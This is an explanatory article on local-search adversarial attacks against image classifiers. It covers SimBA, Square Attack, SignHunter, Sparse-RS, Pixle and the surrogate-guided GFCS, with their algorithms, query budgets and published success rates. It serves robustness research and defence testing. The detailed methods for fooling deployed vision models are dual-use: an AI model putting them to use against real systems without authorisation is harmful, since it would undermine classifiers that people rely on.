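# Hill climbing and other local search for adversarial images

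## What local search on an image classifier is

Hill climbing is an optimisation method that repeatedly makes a small change to a solution and keeps the change only if the result is better. It is a form of local search, which looks for improvements only among close neighbours of the current solution. When the target is an image classifier, the solution is a slightly altered picture, and "better" means that the classifier is closer to a wrong answer. Local search is popular for testing classifiers because it needs only their outputs.

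An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. A common input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. Attackers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. The classifier, nowadays a neural network, turns the list into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a changed copy of a picture, where the model classifies the original correctly and the copy incorrectly. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) defines it this way, so a picture that the model already misclassified does not count as a success. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) also requires the copy to lie within a norm limit ε of the original and to remain a valid image, with every pixel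 value between 0 and 1.

That last condition matters. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan changed one random pixel at a time in images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, and allowed values far outside the valid range. At their strongest setting, changing a single pixel flipped the prediction for almost 80% of the pixels they picked.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong class. A targeted attack has to produce a class the attacker chose beforehand, such as "school bus" for a photograph of a cat, and this takes far more queries (a query is one image sent to the model and the answer it returns). Against Inception v3, a network for the thousand-class ImageNet photographs, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed an average of 197 queries to get any wrong class and 4,584 to get a randomly chosen target class.

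### How far the image may move

The norm decides what counts as distance. Take a toy image of four numbers, (0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40), and change it to (0.53, 0.20, 0.76, 0.40). The difference is (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0), and the three usual norms give it three sizes:

- l0 counts the entries that changed: 2.
- l2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- l∞ is the largest single change: 0.04.

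This change therefore meets an l∞ limit of 0.04 but exceeds an l2 limit of 0.04. The gap between the two norms is much larger on full-size images. Andriushchenko and colleagues used an l∞ limit of 0.05 on ImageNet, so each of an image's 150,528 numbers could change by up to 0.05. Changing all of them by 0.05 gives an l2 length of 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19.4, while their l2 limit on the same data was 5. A success rate under one norm is therefore a poor guide to the success rate under another. A common limit also doesn't guarantee an invisible change. They report that 0.05 leaves visible marks, which disappear at 4/255, or roughly 0.016.

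Papers also differ in what they count for l0. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan count a pixel once, however many of its colour values change. Others count each changed colour value, so a 3 × 3 square changed in all three colours has size 27 instead of 9.

### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model. Black-box attacks are score-based if the queries return class probabilities or other class scores, such as logits (the raw numbers that the network converts into probabilities), and label-only if they return only the predicted class. Papers also call label-only attacks "decision-based" or "hard-label".

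Suppose a change lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.50 to 0.41, but "cat" is still the top label. A score-based attacker can see that the change helped, but a label-only attacker sees "cat" both times, so label-only searches need some other quantity to improve. Some attackers also have a surrogate model, a network of their own that they use to find changes that may also work on the target.

### The task and the loss

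Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, state the task with both of its limits. In the notation of this subject, with x the original image, x′ the changed one, y the true class and B the query budget:

> minimise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and number of queries ≤ B

The attack has a query budget because each query takes time and costs money. When Guo and colleagues attacked Google's vision service, Google charged $1.50 per thousand images, so 10,000 queries on one image cost $15.

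L is the loss, the number that the search tries to push down. Guo and colleagues use the probability of the true class, as Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan did before them. Andriushchenko and colleagues use the margin loss, the true class's score minus the highest other score. The two often agree, but they don't have to. Here is an invented case with three classes:

| Image | Cat (true) | Fox | Dog | Margin loss |
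|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Candidate A | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Candidate B | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

A search on the true-class probability accepts A and rejects B. A search on the margin loss does the reverse, which seems better here because B is much closer to being classified as a fox. The margin loss also has a clear stopping point, since the model errs once the loss falls below zero. The true-class probability has no such threshold. A cat probability of 0.40 is still a correct answer if fox has 0.35, but a wrong one if fox has 0.55. This does not prove that the margin loss saves queries in practice. The attacks of Guo and of Andriushchenko differ in their moves as well as their losses, so the gap between their results cannot be attributed to the loss alone.

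For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues first tried the obvious adaptation of the margin loss (highest other score minus target score) and found that it wasted queries. They guess that the strongest rival class keeps changing during the run, so that changes made against one rival undo those made against another. They switched to cross-entropy on the target class, which uses the scores of all classes at once.

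*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss that is easy to confuse with the margin loss. It is the top score minus the second-highest score, whichever classes those are. The two losses are equal while the model classifies the image correctly, but once the model misclassifies it, the margin loss is negative and this loss is positive.

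### The loop

Nearly every score-based local search fits the following scheme.

```
current ← starting image          # the original, or the original plus a first change
best    ← loss of current         # costs 1 query
used    ← 1

while best ≥ 0 and used < B:      # STOPPING RULE
    candidate ← current after one random move         # NEIGHBOURHOOD
    candidate ← candidate, clipped to the norm limit and to the range 0..1
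    new  ← loss of candidate      # costs 1 query
    used ← used + 1
    if new < best:                # ACCEPTANCE RULE
        current ← candidate
        best    ← new

return current, and "success" if best < 0
```

In a short example run, the original image has a margin loss of 0.20. The first candidate gives 0.23, so the search discards it. The second gives 0.12 and becomes the current image. A further change to that image gives −0.01, and the search stops after four queries. The discarded candidate took one query, the same as each useful one, so most of the work on these attacks aims to propose fewer bad candidates.

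The capitals mark the designer's three decisions. The neighbourhood is the set of images that one move can reach from the current image. A move may change a single colour value or the strength of a wave pattern, as in Guo and colleagues' SimBA, or recolour a square, as in Square Attack. The acceptance rule determines which candidates to keep. The stopping rule usually has two parts. In *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting models against these attacks, the loop runs while the margin loss is above zero and budget remains. The paper also notes that producing one new image can take several queries, so the number of iterations may be lower than the number of queries used.

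### First improvement, best improvement, local optimum

The scheme above uses first improvement, which accepts the first candidate that lowers the loss. Best improvement queries the whole neighbourhood and takes the candidate that lowers the loss most. Ochoa, Verel and Tomassini (2012), in *First-improvement vs. Best-improvement Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes*, call first improvement greedy ascent and best improvement steepest ascent, because general optimisation often aims to maximise an objective. The same logic applies when an attacker minimises the loss.

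A local optimum is an image that no single move improves, though it may not fool the model. Suppose a perturbation consists of two squares, each lighter (+) or darker (−) than the original, and a move flips one square. Let the margin loss be 0.10 at (+,+), 0.15 at (−,+), 0.12 at (+,−) and −0.05 at (−,−). A search at (+,+) is stuck because flipping either square alone raises the loss, although flipping both would fool the model.

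If the search starts at (−,+) instead, both flips are improvements. Best improvement uses two queries to compare 0.10 with −0.05, and succeeds. First improvement takes whichever flip it tries first, so half the time it succeeds after one query and half the time it gets stuck at the local optimum (+,+). A restart, meaning a new run on the same image from another starting point or random seed, gives it another chance. A larger neighbourhood would also help, because (+,+) would not be a local optimum if a single move could flip both squares.

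If a move adds or subtracts a fixed amount at one colour value, a real image of 224 × 224 pixels has 301,056 neighbours, and a budget of 10,000 queries covers about 3% of them. That is too few for even one step of best improvement over the full neighbourhood, and the tester can't really know whether a search has reached a local optimum. *Memetic Algorithms Beat Evolutionary Algorithms on the Class of Hurdle Problems* (2018) describes a first-improvement search that goes through the neighbours in random order and halts once it has visited all of them without a gain, which would prove that it had reached a local optimum. *Local Optima Networks* (2014) describes the looser form that attacks use, which draws a random neighbour each time. With random draws, a long run of rejections only suggests that the search has reached a local optimum.

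### Gradients, estimated and exact

The main alternative to local search, in the division that *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and many other papers make, is to estimate the gradient. The gradient is a list with one entry per input number, and each entry says how fast the loss rises when that number rises. The plainest estimate nudges one number up by a small h, then down by h, and divides the difference in loss by 2h. Bhambri, Muku and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models*, note that this takes two queries per input number, which for the 224 × 224 image means 301,056 queries before the image has moved at all. Cheaper estimators nudge the whole image in m random directions u, weight each direction by the change in loss along it, and average:

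> estimated gradient = (1/m) · Σ [L(x + μu) − L(x)] / μ · u

The attacker then steps against the average, using the probes only as measurements. In local search, every probe is a possible next image, and the attacker uses only the sign of the change, so a drop of 0.001 and a drop of 0.1 lead to the same decision. The two approaches can overlap, though. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) classes SignHunter as an estimator of the gradient's signs, yet SignHunter flips the signs of blocks and keeps each flip that helps, which looks a lot like hill climbing.

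An attacker with white-box access doesn't need to estimate the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes it exactly from the model's parameters, moves the image a step against it, brings the image back inside the norm limit if necessary, and repeats. PGD is the usual benchmark for black-box searches and uses much more information than they do, but it can fail badly when a defence makes the gradients useless without making the model any safer, an effect known as gradient masking. In one test by Andriushchenko and colleagues, a defence that averages predictions over random variations of the image kept 76.1% robust accuracy on ImageNet under PGD, meaning that the model still classified that share of all test images correctly, but only 0.4% under Square Attack. The test used a straightforward PGD against a weak defence, so it doesn't show that local search is the stronger attack in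 general, but it does show why a tester who has the parameters might still run a local search.

### From 1963 to 2026

The accept-if-better rule is much older than attacks on neural networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues credit it to Rastrigin, who introduced random search in 1963. In his version, each step had a fixed length and a uniformly random direction.

Local search reached deep networks in 2016. The first black-box entry in Bhambri and colleagues' chronology is a surrogate-model attack from February of that year, and Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's work follows in December. They first changed 50 random pixels in an ImageNet image and checked the prediction, restarting from the original up to 5,000 times per image, so no trial built on an earlier one. They then used a greedy local search, LocSearchAdv, which changes the pixels that most lower the true-class probability. It lacks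 the reject step of the loop above, which SimBA and Square Attack, both from 2019, include.

Those two are still the standard examples. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) presents them as the random-search alternative to estimating gradients, and people who build defences still test against Square Attack. Javeri and colleagues tested Square Attack with 1,000 queries per image and an l∞ limit of 0.05. It fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 99.47% of ImageNet pictures, using 134 queries per success, and an undefended vision transformer on 97.90%. Bandits, which estimates gradients, fooled them on 87.05% and 76.46%. Undefended networks are easy to fool, but the transformer result shows that the attack can work on a different kind of network from the convolutional ones for which Andriushchenko and colleagues designed its squares.

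Chen and colleagues ran six score-based attacks, including SimBA and Square Attack, inside a diffusion model, which generates an image step by step from a compressed code. SimBA and Square Attack still accept a change only if it improves the attack, but they change the code instead of the pixels. The finished image doesn't have to stay within a norm limit. It only has to look natural, which is a looser requirement.

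## Candidate changes along single pixels and frequencies

In SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack), the method of Guo and colleagues, the tester chooses only a list of directions and a step size. This makes it useful for studying how much the choice of candidate changes matters.

A direction is a pattern the size of the image, with one number for every colour value. The search adds or subtracts a small multiple of the pattern. The list of directions has to be orthonormal, meaning each pattern has an l2 length of 1 and any two patterns are perpendicular (the products of their matching entries add up to zero). In the simplest list, each pattern has a 1 at a single colour value and zeros everywhere else, so a move makes one pixel a little more or less red, green or blue.

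### How SimBA takes a step

Write q for a direction and ε for the step size. In SimBA's formulas, ε is not the norm limit. One round goes like this:

1. Draw q at random from the directions not yet used.
2. Query the current image plus εq. If the probability of the true class has fallen, keep this image and start the next round.
3. Otherwise query the current image minus εq, and keep that one if the probability has fallen.
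4. If neither image helped, drop q and leave the current image as it was.

The search stops when the true class is no longer the top prediction. Suppose the true class, "cat", has a probability of 0.500, and adding 0.2 to one red value raises it to 0.503. SimBA then subtracts 0.2 instead, gets 0.496, and keeps the change, having used two queries. If the addition had worked, SimBA would have skipped the subtraction. The subtraction would rarely have helped, because the probability changes almost linearly over a short step, so if one sign lowers it, the other usually raises it. Guo and colleagues report an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update.

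Drawing directions without replacement prevents later steps from cancelling or adding to earlier ones. It also prevents the search from retrying a direction that was useless at the start but might help after 300 other changes.

### How far T steps can go

After T accepted steps, the total change to the image is

> δ = ±εq₁ ± εq₂ ± … ± εq_T

The squared l2 length of δ is the product of this sum with itself. Each cross term contains the product of two different directions, which is zero because they are perpendicular. That leaves T terms, each equal to ε² because every direction has length 1:

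> ‖δ‖² = Tε², so ‖δ‖ = √T · ε

For example, three steps of 0.2 on a toy image of four numbers might give the change (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0.2). Its length is √(3 × 0.2²) = √3 × 0.2, or about 0.35. Clipping the pixels to the valid range can only shorten the change, so √T·ε is an upper bound on its length after T steps of size ε.

The formula converts an l2 limit into a maximum number of accepted steps. With a limit of 5 and a step size of 0.2, SimBA can accept 625 steps before it reaches the limit, so the norm limit is also an implicit stopping rule. A step size of 0.1 allows 2,500 steps, and a step size of 0.4 allows only 156.

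So is a small step better? Guo and colleagues measured the drop in probability along randomly drawn directions on a ResNet-50 and found that, on average, it was nearly proportional to the step size. Suppose that this holds for the whole run, so each accepted step lowers the probability by c·ε, and that fooling the model takes a total drop of D. Then:

> T = D / (cε) and ‖δ‖ = √T · ε = √(Dε / c)

Halving the step size doubles the number of steps needed and makes the final change about 29% shorter. If the search instead runs until it reaches a fixed l2 limit, halving the step size allows four times as many steps, each half as effective, so the total drop doubles. A small step therefore suits a tight norm limit, and a large step is better when the number of queries is tightly limited. These are rough guides because c varies as the image changes during a real run. Guo and colleagues used a step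 size of 0.2 throughout, and their untargeted perturbations were 3.98 long on average, which corresponds to about 400 accepted steps.

### Single pixels or waves

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves look like broad bands of light and dark, and high-frequency waves look like fine stripes or checks. SimBA-DCT uses these waves as its directions. Because they are orthonormal, the rest of SimBA stays the same and the √T·ε bound still holds. SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest 1/8 of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 of the frequencies whenever it has used them all.

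A step of 0.2 along a wave has the same l2 length as a step of 0.2 on one colour value, so the two count equally toward an l2 limit. But the step along the wave is spread over the 50,176 values of one colour channel and changes each by only about 0.0009. It is useless under a limit on the number of changed pixels because it changes nearly all of them.

The waves are much more likely to help. When Guo and colleagues sampled directions at random, 73% of the single-pixel directions lowered the true-class probability with one sign or the other, against 98% of the low-frequency waves. A useless direction costs two queries, so per hundred directions SimBA wastes about 54 queries on pixels and about 4 on waves. The waves also lowered the probability more per step. On 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, with a ResNet-50 as the target, this gave:

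| Attack | Median queries | Mean queries | Mean l2 length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, pixels | 944 | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| Untargeted, DCT | 582 | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| Targeted, pixels | 7,038 | 7,899 | 9.53 | 100% |
| Targeted, DCT | 4,854 | 8,824 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

In the targeted rows, the median image takes about 30% fewer queries with waves than with pixels, but a few images take so many that the mean is higher with waves. Guo and colleagues say that SimBA-DCT still had no solution for about 2.5% of the targeted images after 60,000 queries (their success rate implies 3.5%), while single-pixel moves eventually solved every one. There are probably some images for which no combination of the smooth waves reaches the target class. A tester who wants a quick first result should probably start with waves and then try a pixel search on the images that fail.

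The advantage of frequencies over pixels also depends on image size. On CIFAR-10, where images are 32 pixels wide, targeted attacks took a median of 297 queries with pixels and 312 with frequencies, and both always succeeded. A small image has far fewer directions to search, so restricting the search to some of them doesn't save queries.

Guo and colleagues also tried SimBA on Google's vision service, which returns a short list of labels with probabilities instead of a score for every class. They defined success as removing the original top three labels, and used the highest probability still assigned to any of the three as the loss. Pixel changes succeeded on close to 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries, compared with 25% for a label-only attack.

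### Single-coordinate moves on recent networks

All of these results are from 2019, and the ImageNet results are for convolutional networks. The closest thing to a current test is a 2026 diffusion-model experiment by Chen and colleagues. Its eleven target models included ConvNeXt (a modernised convolutional network), the vision transformers ViT, Swin and DeiT, and two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention.

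SimBA was by far the weakest of the six attacks. On average, the networks classified 89.4% of the clean images correctly. After SimBA, they still classified 79.6% correctly with up to 360 queries per image, and 70.8% with up to 720. Under the same two limits, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 37.7% and 24.1%, and the best gradient estimator reduced it to 21.3% and 12.1%. With up to 720 queries, SimBA left accuracy at 87.8% for ConvNeXt and 85.9% for Swin, but at 51.4% for the larger Mixer.

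SimBA's results here are more likely due to the 720-query budget than to any resistance in new architectures. The same attack left an old ResNet-50 at 72.7%, and in the original pixel experiments more than half of the ResNet-50 images needed over 720 queries. A search that changes one number per query can't change many numbers within that budget, and Chen and colleagues found that attacks that change every number at once did best. SimBA's pictures did stay closest to the originals on all seven similarity measures they used. Because the moves in Chen and colleagues' experiment change the code and not the pixels, we can't tell from it how quickly ordinary pixel or wave moves would fool a transformer.

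### When only a few pixels may change

SimBA with pixel moves changes few pixels at first, but each accepted step may change a new one, so 400 steps can exceed a limit of 50 pixels. Under such a limit, the main question is which pixels to change, and there are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 pixels from a 224 × 224 image. A search that can't restore a pixel after changing it will probably get stuck with a poor choice.

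*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) solves this by swapping pixels, so that the number changed is always exactly k, the limit. The search picks k pixels at random and sets each to one of eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each 0 or 1. In each round it restores some of the changed pixels to their original colours and gives random extreme colours to the same number of untouched pixels. It keeps the new set if the margin loss falls. Early rounds swap many pixels and later rounds only a few, on a schedule scaled to the query budget.

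With a limit of 150 changed pixels, the attack fooled a VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) on every ImageNet picture it had classified correctly, with a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. With a limit of 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the picture, and 10,000 queries, it reduced robust accuracy to 1.8% on the VGG-16 and 4.2% on a ResNet-50. The gradient-based attack PGD, adapted to the same pixel limit, reduced it only to 13.0% and 18.8%. Croce and colleagues attribute PGD's weaker results to the pixel limit. Each pixel is either in the changed set or not, and a gradient, which describes the effect of tiny changes, is a poor guide to that choice.

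The gap was larger on a CIFAR-10 network trained on l2-limited adversarial images. When the attacks could change up to 24 pixels, the network's robust accuracy was 31.3% under PGD and 14.3% under Sparse-RS. A tester who ran only PGD, the white-box attack, would have overstated its robust accuracy by more than a factor of two.

Two of the same researchers had tried a more thorough method a year earlier. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, describe CornerSearch, which begins by testing every pixel in all eight extreme colours, one change at a time. It ranks these changes by how far each pushes the scores towards another class, then combines k changes drawn from the top N of the ranking. The draw favours the top of the list:

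> P(rank i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N²

With N = 100, each draw has a 1.99% chance of picking the best change and a 0.01% chance of picking the hundredth-best. The search starts with pairs of changes (k = 2) and increases k until the model makes an error or k reaches a maximum.

Croce and Hein call this local search, though it never builds on an earlier combination and therefore can't get stuck at a local optimum. The tester can also send images to the model in large batches. But the ranking comes from single changes to the original picture, so it can miss pixels that have little effect alone but a large effect together. The bigger problem is that the first stage takes eight queries per pixel, which is 8,192 on CIFAR-10 and 401,408 on a 224 × 224 image. With 600,000 queries per ImageNet picture and 50 pixels, CornerSearch left the VGG-16 with 18.0% robust accuracy, ten times what Sparse-RS left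 with 10,000 queries. Because CornerSearch needs so many queries, Croce and colleagues ran it on only 100 pictures, against 500 for Sparse-RS. Its figures are therefore less certain, but the difference is too large to be due to chance in sampling.

Extreme colours are also easy to see. In one picture from Croce and Hein, the attack changed only 0.04% of the pixels, but the dots are obvious. Their alternative changes a pixel's brightness instead of its colour. The size of the change depends on how much the neighbouring pixels vary, and the method skips any pixel on a straight horizontal or vertical edge. On the same picture, this changed 2.7% of the pixels without leaving visible marks. These restricted moves fooled ordinary models only 50 to 70% of the time.

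### Rearranging the pixels that are already there

*Pixle* (Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2022) picks a small patch of the image at random and copies its pixels to other places in the same image, overwriting what was there, so it adds no new colours. It queries the model with up to 50 such candidates, keeps the one that lowers the true-class probability most, and starts again from that image.

The size of the patch sets the trade between queries and changed pixels. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

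| Patch side | Success rate | Mean queries | Mean pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 1,417 | 29 |
| 3 | 98.0% | 341 | 156 |
| 5 | 99.5% | 223 | 286 |

Larger patches cause a misclassification sooner but change some pixels unnecessarily. SimBA's step size involves a similar tradeoff, since larger steps also work sooner but can make the perturbation's l2 norm larger than necessary.

Pomponi and colleagues also tested where to put the copied pixels, using a small VGG network on CIFAR-10. Always choosing the place where the new colour differed most from the old one had a success rate of only 17.6%. Choosing at random, but with a higher probability for places where the colours differed more, raised it to 99.3% with a mean of 536 queries. They explain that a fixed rule keeps the search from exploring, so it gets stuck. Completely random places had a similar success rate in their patch-size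 experiment, 99.1%, with a mean of 343 queries. Favouring places with a similar colour took 605 queries but changed only 3 pixels on average, compared with 7 for random places.

Pixle and Sparse-RS seem similarly strong, but the published results don't show which is stronger. Pomponi and colleagues compared Pixle with two evolutionary attacks but not with Sparse-RS. Their pixel counts are averages with a large spread, whereas Sparse-RS has a fixed pixel limit for every image.

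### Borrowing directions from another network

In *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) tried to build a fixed list of directions that would work better than DCT waves. They collected many adversarial perturbations, extracted the patterns that best summarised them, and gave those patterns to SimBA in order of importance. The patterns worked much better than single pixels, but only about as well as a well-tuned set of DCT waves, which sometimes did slightly better. Lord and colleagues concluded that the DCT is already close to the best that a single fixed list can do.

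Directions that depend on the image give a larger gain. The gradient of a surrogate model's loss at the current image shows how to change every pixel at once to increase that loss, and computing it requires no queries to the target. If the two models have learned similar features, the same change will often increase the target's loss too.

Lord and colleagues call their attack GFCS, for "gradient first, coimage second". It keeps SimBA's accept-if-better rule and replaces the random directions:

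1. Pick a surrogate at random and compute the gradient of its margin loss at the current image, scaled to length 1.
2. Try a step along it on the target, first with one sign and then with the other. Keep the first one that lowers the target's margin loss.
3. If neither helps, try the next surrogate.
4. If no surrogate's gradient helps, give every class a random weight, add up the surrogate's class scores with those weights, and use the gradient of that sum as the direction. Keep drawing new weights until a step helps, then go back to step 1.

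The fallback in step 4 is still much better than guessing pixels. Inception v3 takes 268,203 input numbers but returns only 1,000 class scores. Near a given image, the network is roughly linear, so its scores respond to at most 1,000 independent directions and barely change along the rest. The "coimage" in the attack's name is this small space of directions, and random class weights always produce a direction within it.

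The gradients at successive images may not be perpendicular, so the √T·ε bound no longer applies. In the worst case they all point the same way, and the total change after T steps has length T·ε. GFCS therefore projects each candidate back inside the l2 limit before querying it.

Lord and colleagues attacked 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures per network, with 10,000 queries per picture and a generous l2 limit of about 12.3 for 224 × 224 images. They used a single ResNet-152 as the surrogate. SimBA-ODS uses only the random class weights of step 4, so comparing against it shows what the plain gradients add. The entries are median query counts, with success rates in brackets.

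| Target | SimBA-ODS, step 0.2 | SimBA-ODS, step 2.0 | GFCS, step 2.0 | GFCS without step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 117 (99.5%) | 15 (99.7%) | 6 (99.9%) | (58.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | 91.5 (99.7%) | 11 (99.9%) | 4 (99.9%) | (75.9%) |
| Inception v3 | 275 (95.1%) | 36 (98.5%) | 18 (98.6%) | (38.3%) |

GFCS needed a median of 4 queries on a ResNet-50, far fewer than the 582 of SimBA-DCT, but the two figures come from different experiments and GFCS took steps ten times as long. The step length explains much of the difference. Raising it from 0.2 to 2.0 cut the median of SimBA-ODS to about an eighth, and switching from SimBA-ODS to GFCS at the same step length cut it by another half or more. Steps this long only make sense when the direction is good and the norm limit is loose. When Lord and colleagues lowered the limit to 5, GFCS still needed the fewest queries for most images, but with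 one surrogate its final success rate was slightly lower than that of some slower attacks.

The last column shows how often the surrogate's gradient is not enough on its own. Without the fallback, GFCS failed on a quarter of the pictures for the ResNet-50 and on more than 60% for Inception v3. Using four different networks as surrogates raised the success rate without a fallback to 80.2% on Inception v3 and cut the full attack's median query count from 18 to 9. Targeted attacks rely more on the fallback, using it at some point on more than half of the 1,000 pictures in that test.

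Some failures come from mistakes in the test setup. Inception v3 takes larger images than most networks, and Lord and colleagues found that some published attacks fed those images to a surrogate built for 224 × 224 images without resizing them. The code ran, but the surrogate gave poorer directions because the images were at the wrong scale.

The more serious limit is that GFCS may only work when the surrogate and target are similar. Every target and surrogate in the ImageNet experiments was a convolutional network for the same thousand classes. Developers had hardened one target with a simple form of adversarial training, and GFCS fooled that one too, but Lord and colleagues leave open whether the method would fail on networks that differ more. Newer architectures may make it less effective. One attack that Chen and colleagues used for comparison in 2026, S²I-FGSM, relies only on a surrogate's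 gradients and never queries the target. Averaged over the surrogates, it left a ResNet-50 with 37.2% accuracy, but a ViT with 54.0% and ConvNeXt with 57.1%. GFCS should lose less effectiveness on the newer networks, because querying the target would correct some of its bad directions. Even so, anyone who attacks a transformer with GFCS would do well to include another transformer among the surrogates.

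## Candidate changes in blocks and squares

Under an l∞ limit, each colour value can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change, unlike under an l2 limit or a limit on the number of pixels. Most l∞ searches therefore change every value by the full ε from the first query and search only for the right combination of plus and minus signs.

### Why only +ε and −ε

Near the original image x, the loss is roughly linear in the change δ:

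> L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Here g is the gradient and d is the number of colour values. Each δᵢ appears in only one term and can range from −ε to +ε, so the sum is smallest when δᵢ is −ε wherever gᵢ is positive and +ε wherever gᵢ is negative. The permitted changes form a box, and this choice is one of its corners. For example, if the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε is 0.1, the best change is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which lowers the loss by 0.08. Halving its last entry would lower the loss by only 0.075.

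*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) calls this property separability and uses it to turn the attack into a search over signs. A 224 × 224 image still has 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible combinations of signs, but an attack doesn't need the best one. In the paper's experiments, an attack given the correct signs for only the 30% of values with the largest gradients fooled networks on about 70% of images.

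The argument assumes that the loss is close to linear across the box. If it curves, a change of 0.03 at some pixel may be more effective than a change of 0.05, and the best point may lie inside the box. The valid pixel range also makes some corners of the box unreachable, since a value of 0.98 can rise only to 1, not by the full 0.05.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly leave open whether corners are always enough. Experience with attacks suggests they usually are. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) says that the Parsimonious attack, an older search that splits the image into ever smaller blocks, tries only the extreme values because attacks mostly succeed there. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful l∞ perturbations usually have ±ε almost everywhere. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many attacks push towards the corners anyway. When a corner search fails, there may still be adversarial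 images elsewhere in the box.

Under an l2 limit, the same linear approximation instead makes the best change proportional to the gradient, with large changes where the gradient is large and small ones elsewhere. A search that changes every value equally can change each one only slightly. On the 28 × 28 pictures of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an l2 limit of 3 allows only about 0.107 per pixel. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the two approaches on an MNIST network with an l2 limit of 2. Robust accuracy was 95.9% under SignHunter, which changes all values equally, and 16.7% under the l2 version of Square Attack, which concentrates its changes.

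### SignHunter's coarse-to-fine flips

SignHunter, the attack of Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, starts with an arbitrary sign for every value and then goes through these steps:

1. Flip every sign, and undo the flip if the loss rises.
2. Flip the first half of the signs, then the second half, and judge each flip separately.
3. Do the same with quarters, eighths and so on, down to single values.

Under the linear approximation, flipping a block lowers the loss if the wrong signs in it outweigh the right ones, with each sign weighted by the size of its gradient. One query can therefore test thousands of signs together. For example, if all gradients have the same size, and the starting signs are right in the first half of the image and wrong in the second, SignHunter gets every sign right in three queries. It queries the start, then flips every sign, which leaves the loss unchanged, so it keeps the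 flip. It then flips the first half back. Flipping the signs one at a time would take one query per value, plus one for the start.

That example is close to the best case. A full pass down to single values takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … flips, or 524,287 for a 224 × 224 image. With 10,000 queries, SignHunter completes the round with 4,096 blocks, each about 37 values long, and stops partway through the next. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that a full pass does at least as well as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack that computes the gradient and moves each value by ε according to its sign. The proof again assumes a nearly linear loss, and on ImageNet a normal query budget runs out before the pass ends.

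SignHunter often succeeded well before completing a full pass, which takes about 6,144 queries on CIFAR-10. Under an l2 limit on that dataset, its successes took a mean of 692 queries. It failed on 21% of the images, compared with 32% for FGSM. The attack also worked on an Inception v3 whose developers had trained it on adversarial images made with other networks. With an l∞ limit of 0.0625, the network's error rate on 10,000 ImageNet pictures rose from 26.7% to 40.6% after 20 queries and to 90.8% after 1,000.

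If any of the budget remains after a full pass, SignHunter starts another from the image it has reached. Moving a value from +ε by −ε then returns it to its original level, so the new candidates are no longer corners. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the attack performed worse after each pass, and Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly suspect this is the reason. They suggest steps of 2ε, which lead directly from one corner to another. Square Attack uses steps of this size.

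SignHunter's blocks are also rigid, because they are equal runs of consecutive values regardless of what the image shows. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ask whether blocks adapted to the image would work better, and *Superpixel Attack* takes up that idea by dividing each image into areas based on its content.

### The l∞ Square Attack step by step

Square Attack lets a block lie anywhere in the image. In its l∞ version it works as follows:

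1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, change red, green and blue by +ε or −ε, with a random sign for each colour.
2. Take the current side length h from a schedule, and place an h × h square at a random position inside the image.
3. Draw one sign for each colour channel, which gives eight possible colours, and add +2ε or −2ε to all the square's values in that channel.
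4. Clip every value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Query the result, keep it if the margin loss has fallen, and return to step 2 unless the model errs.

The clipping in step 4 is the projection. If the original value is 0.40, the limit is 0.05 and the current value is 0.45, adding −0.10 gives 0.35, the lowest value allowed. Adding +0.10 gives 0.55, which the clipping returns to 0.45. In effect, a new square overwrites any earlier change in the area it covers, so it can undo an earlier mistake. SimBA can't do this because it never reuses a direction.

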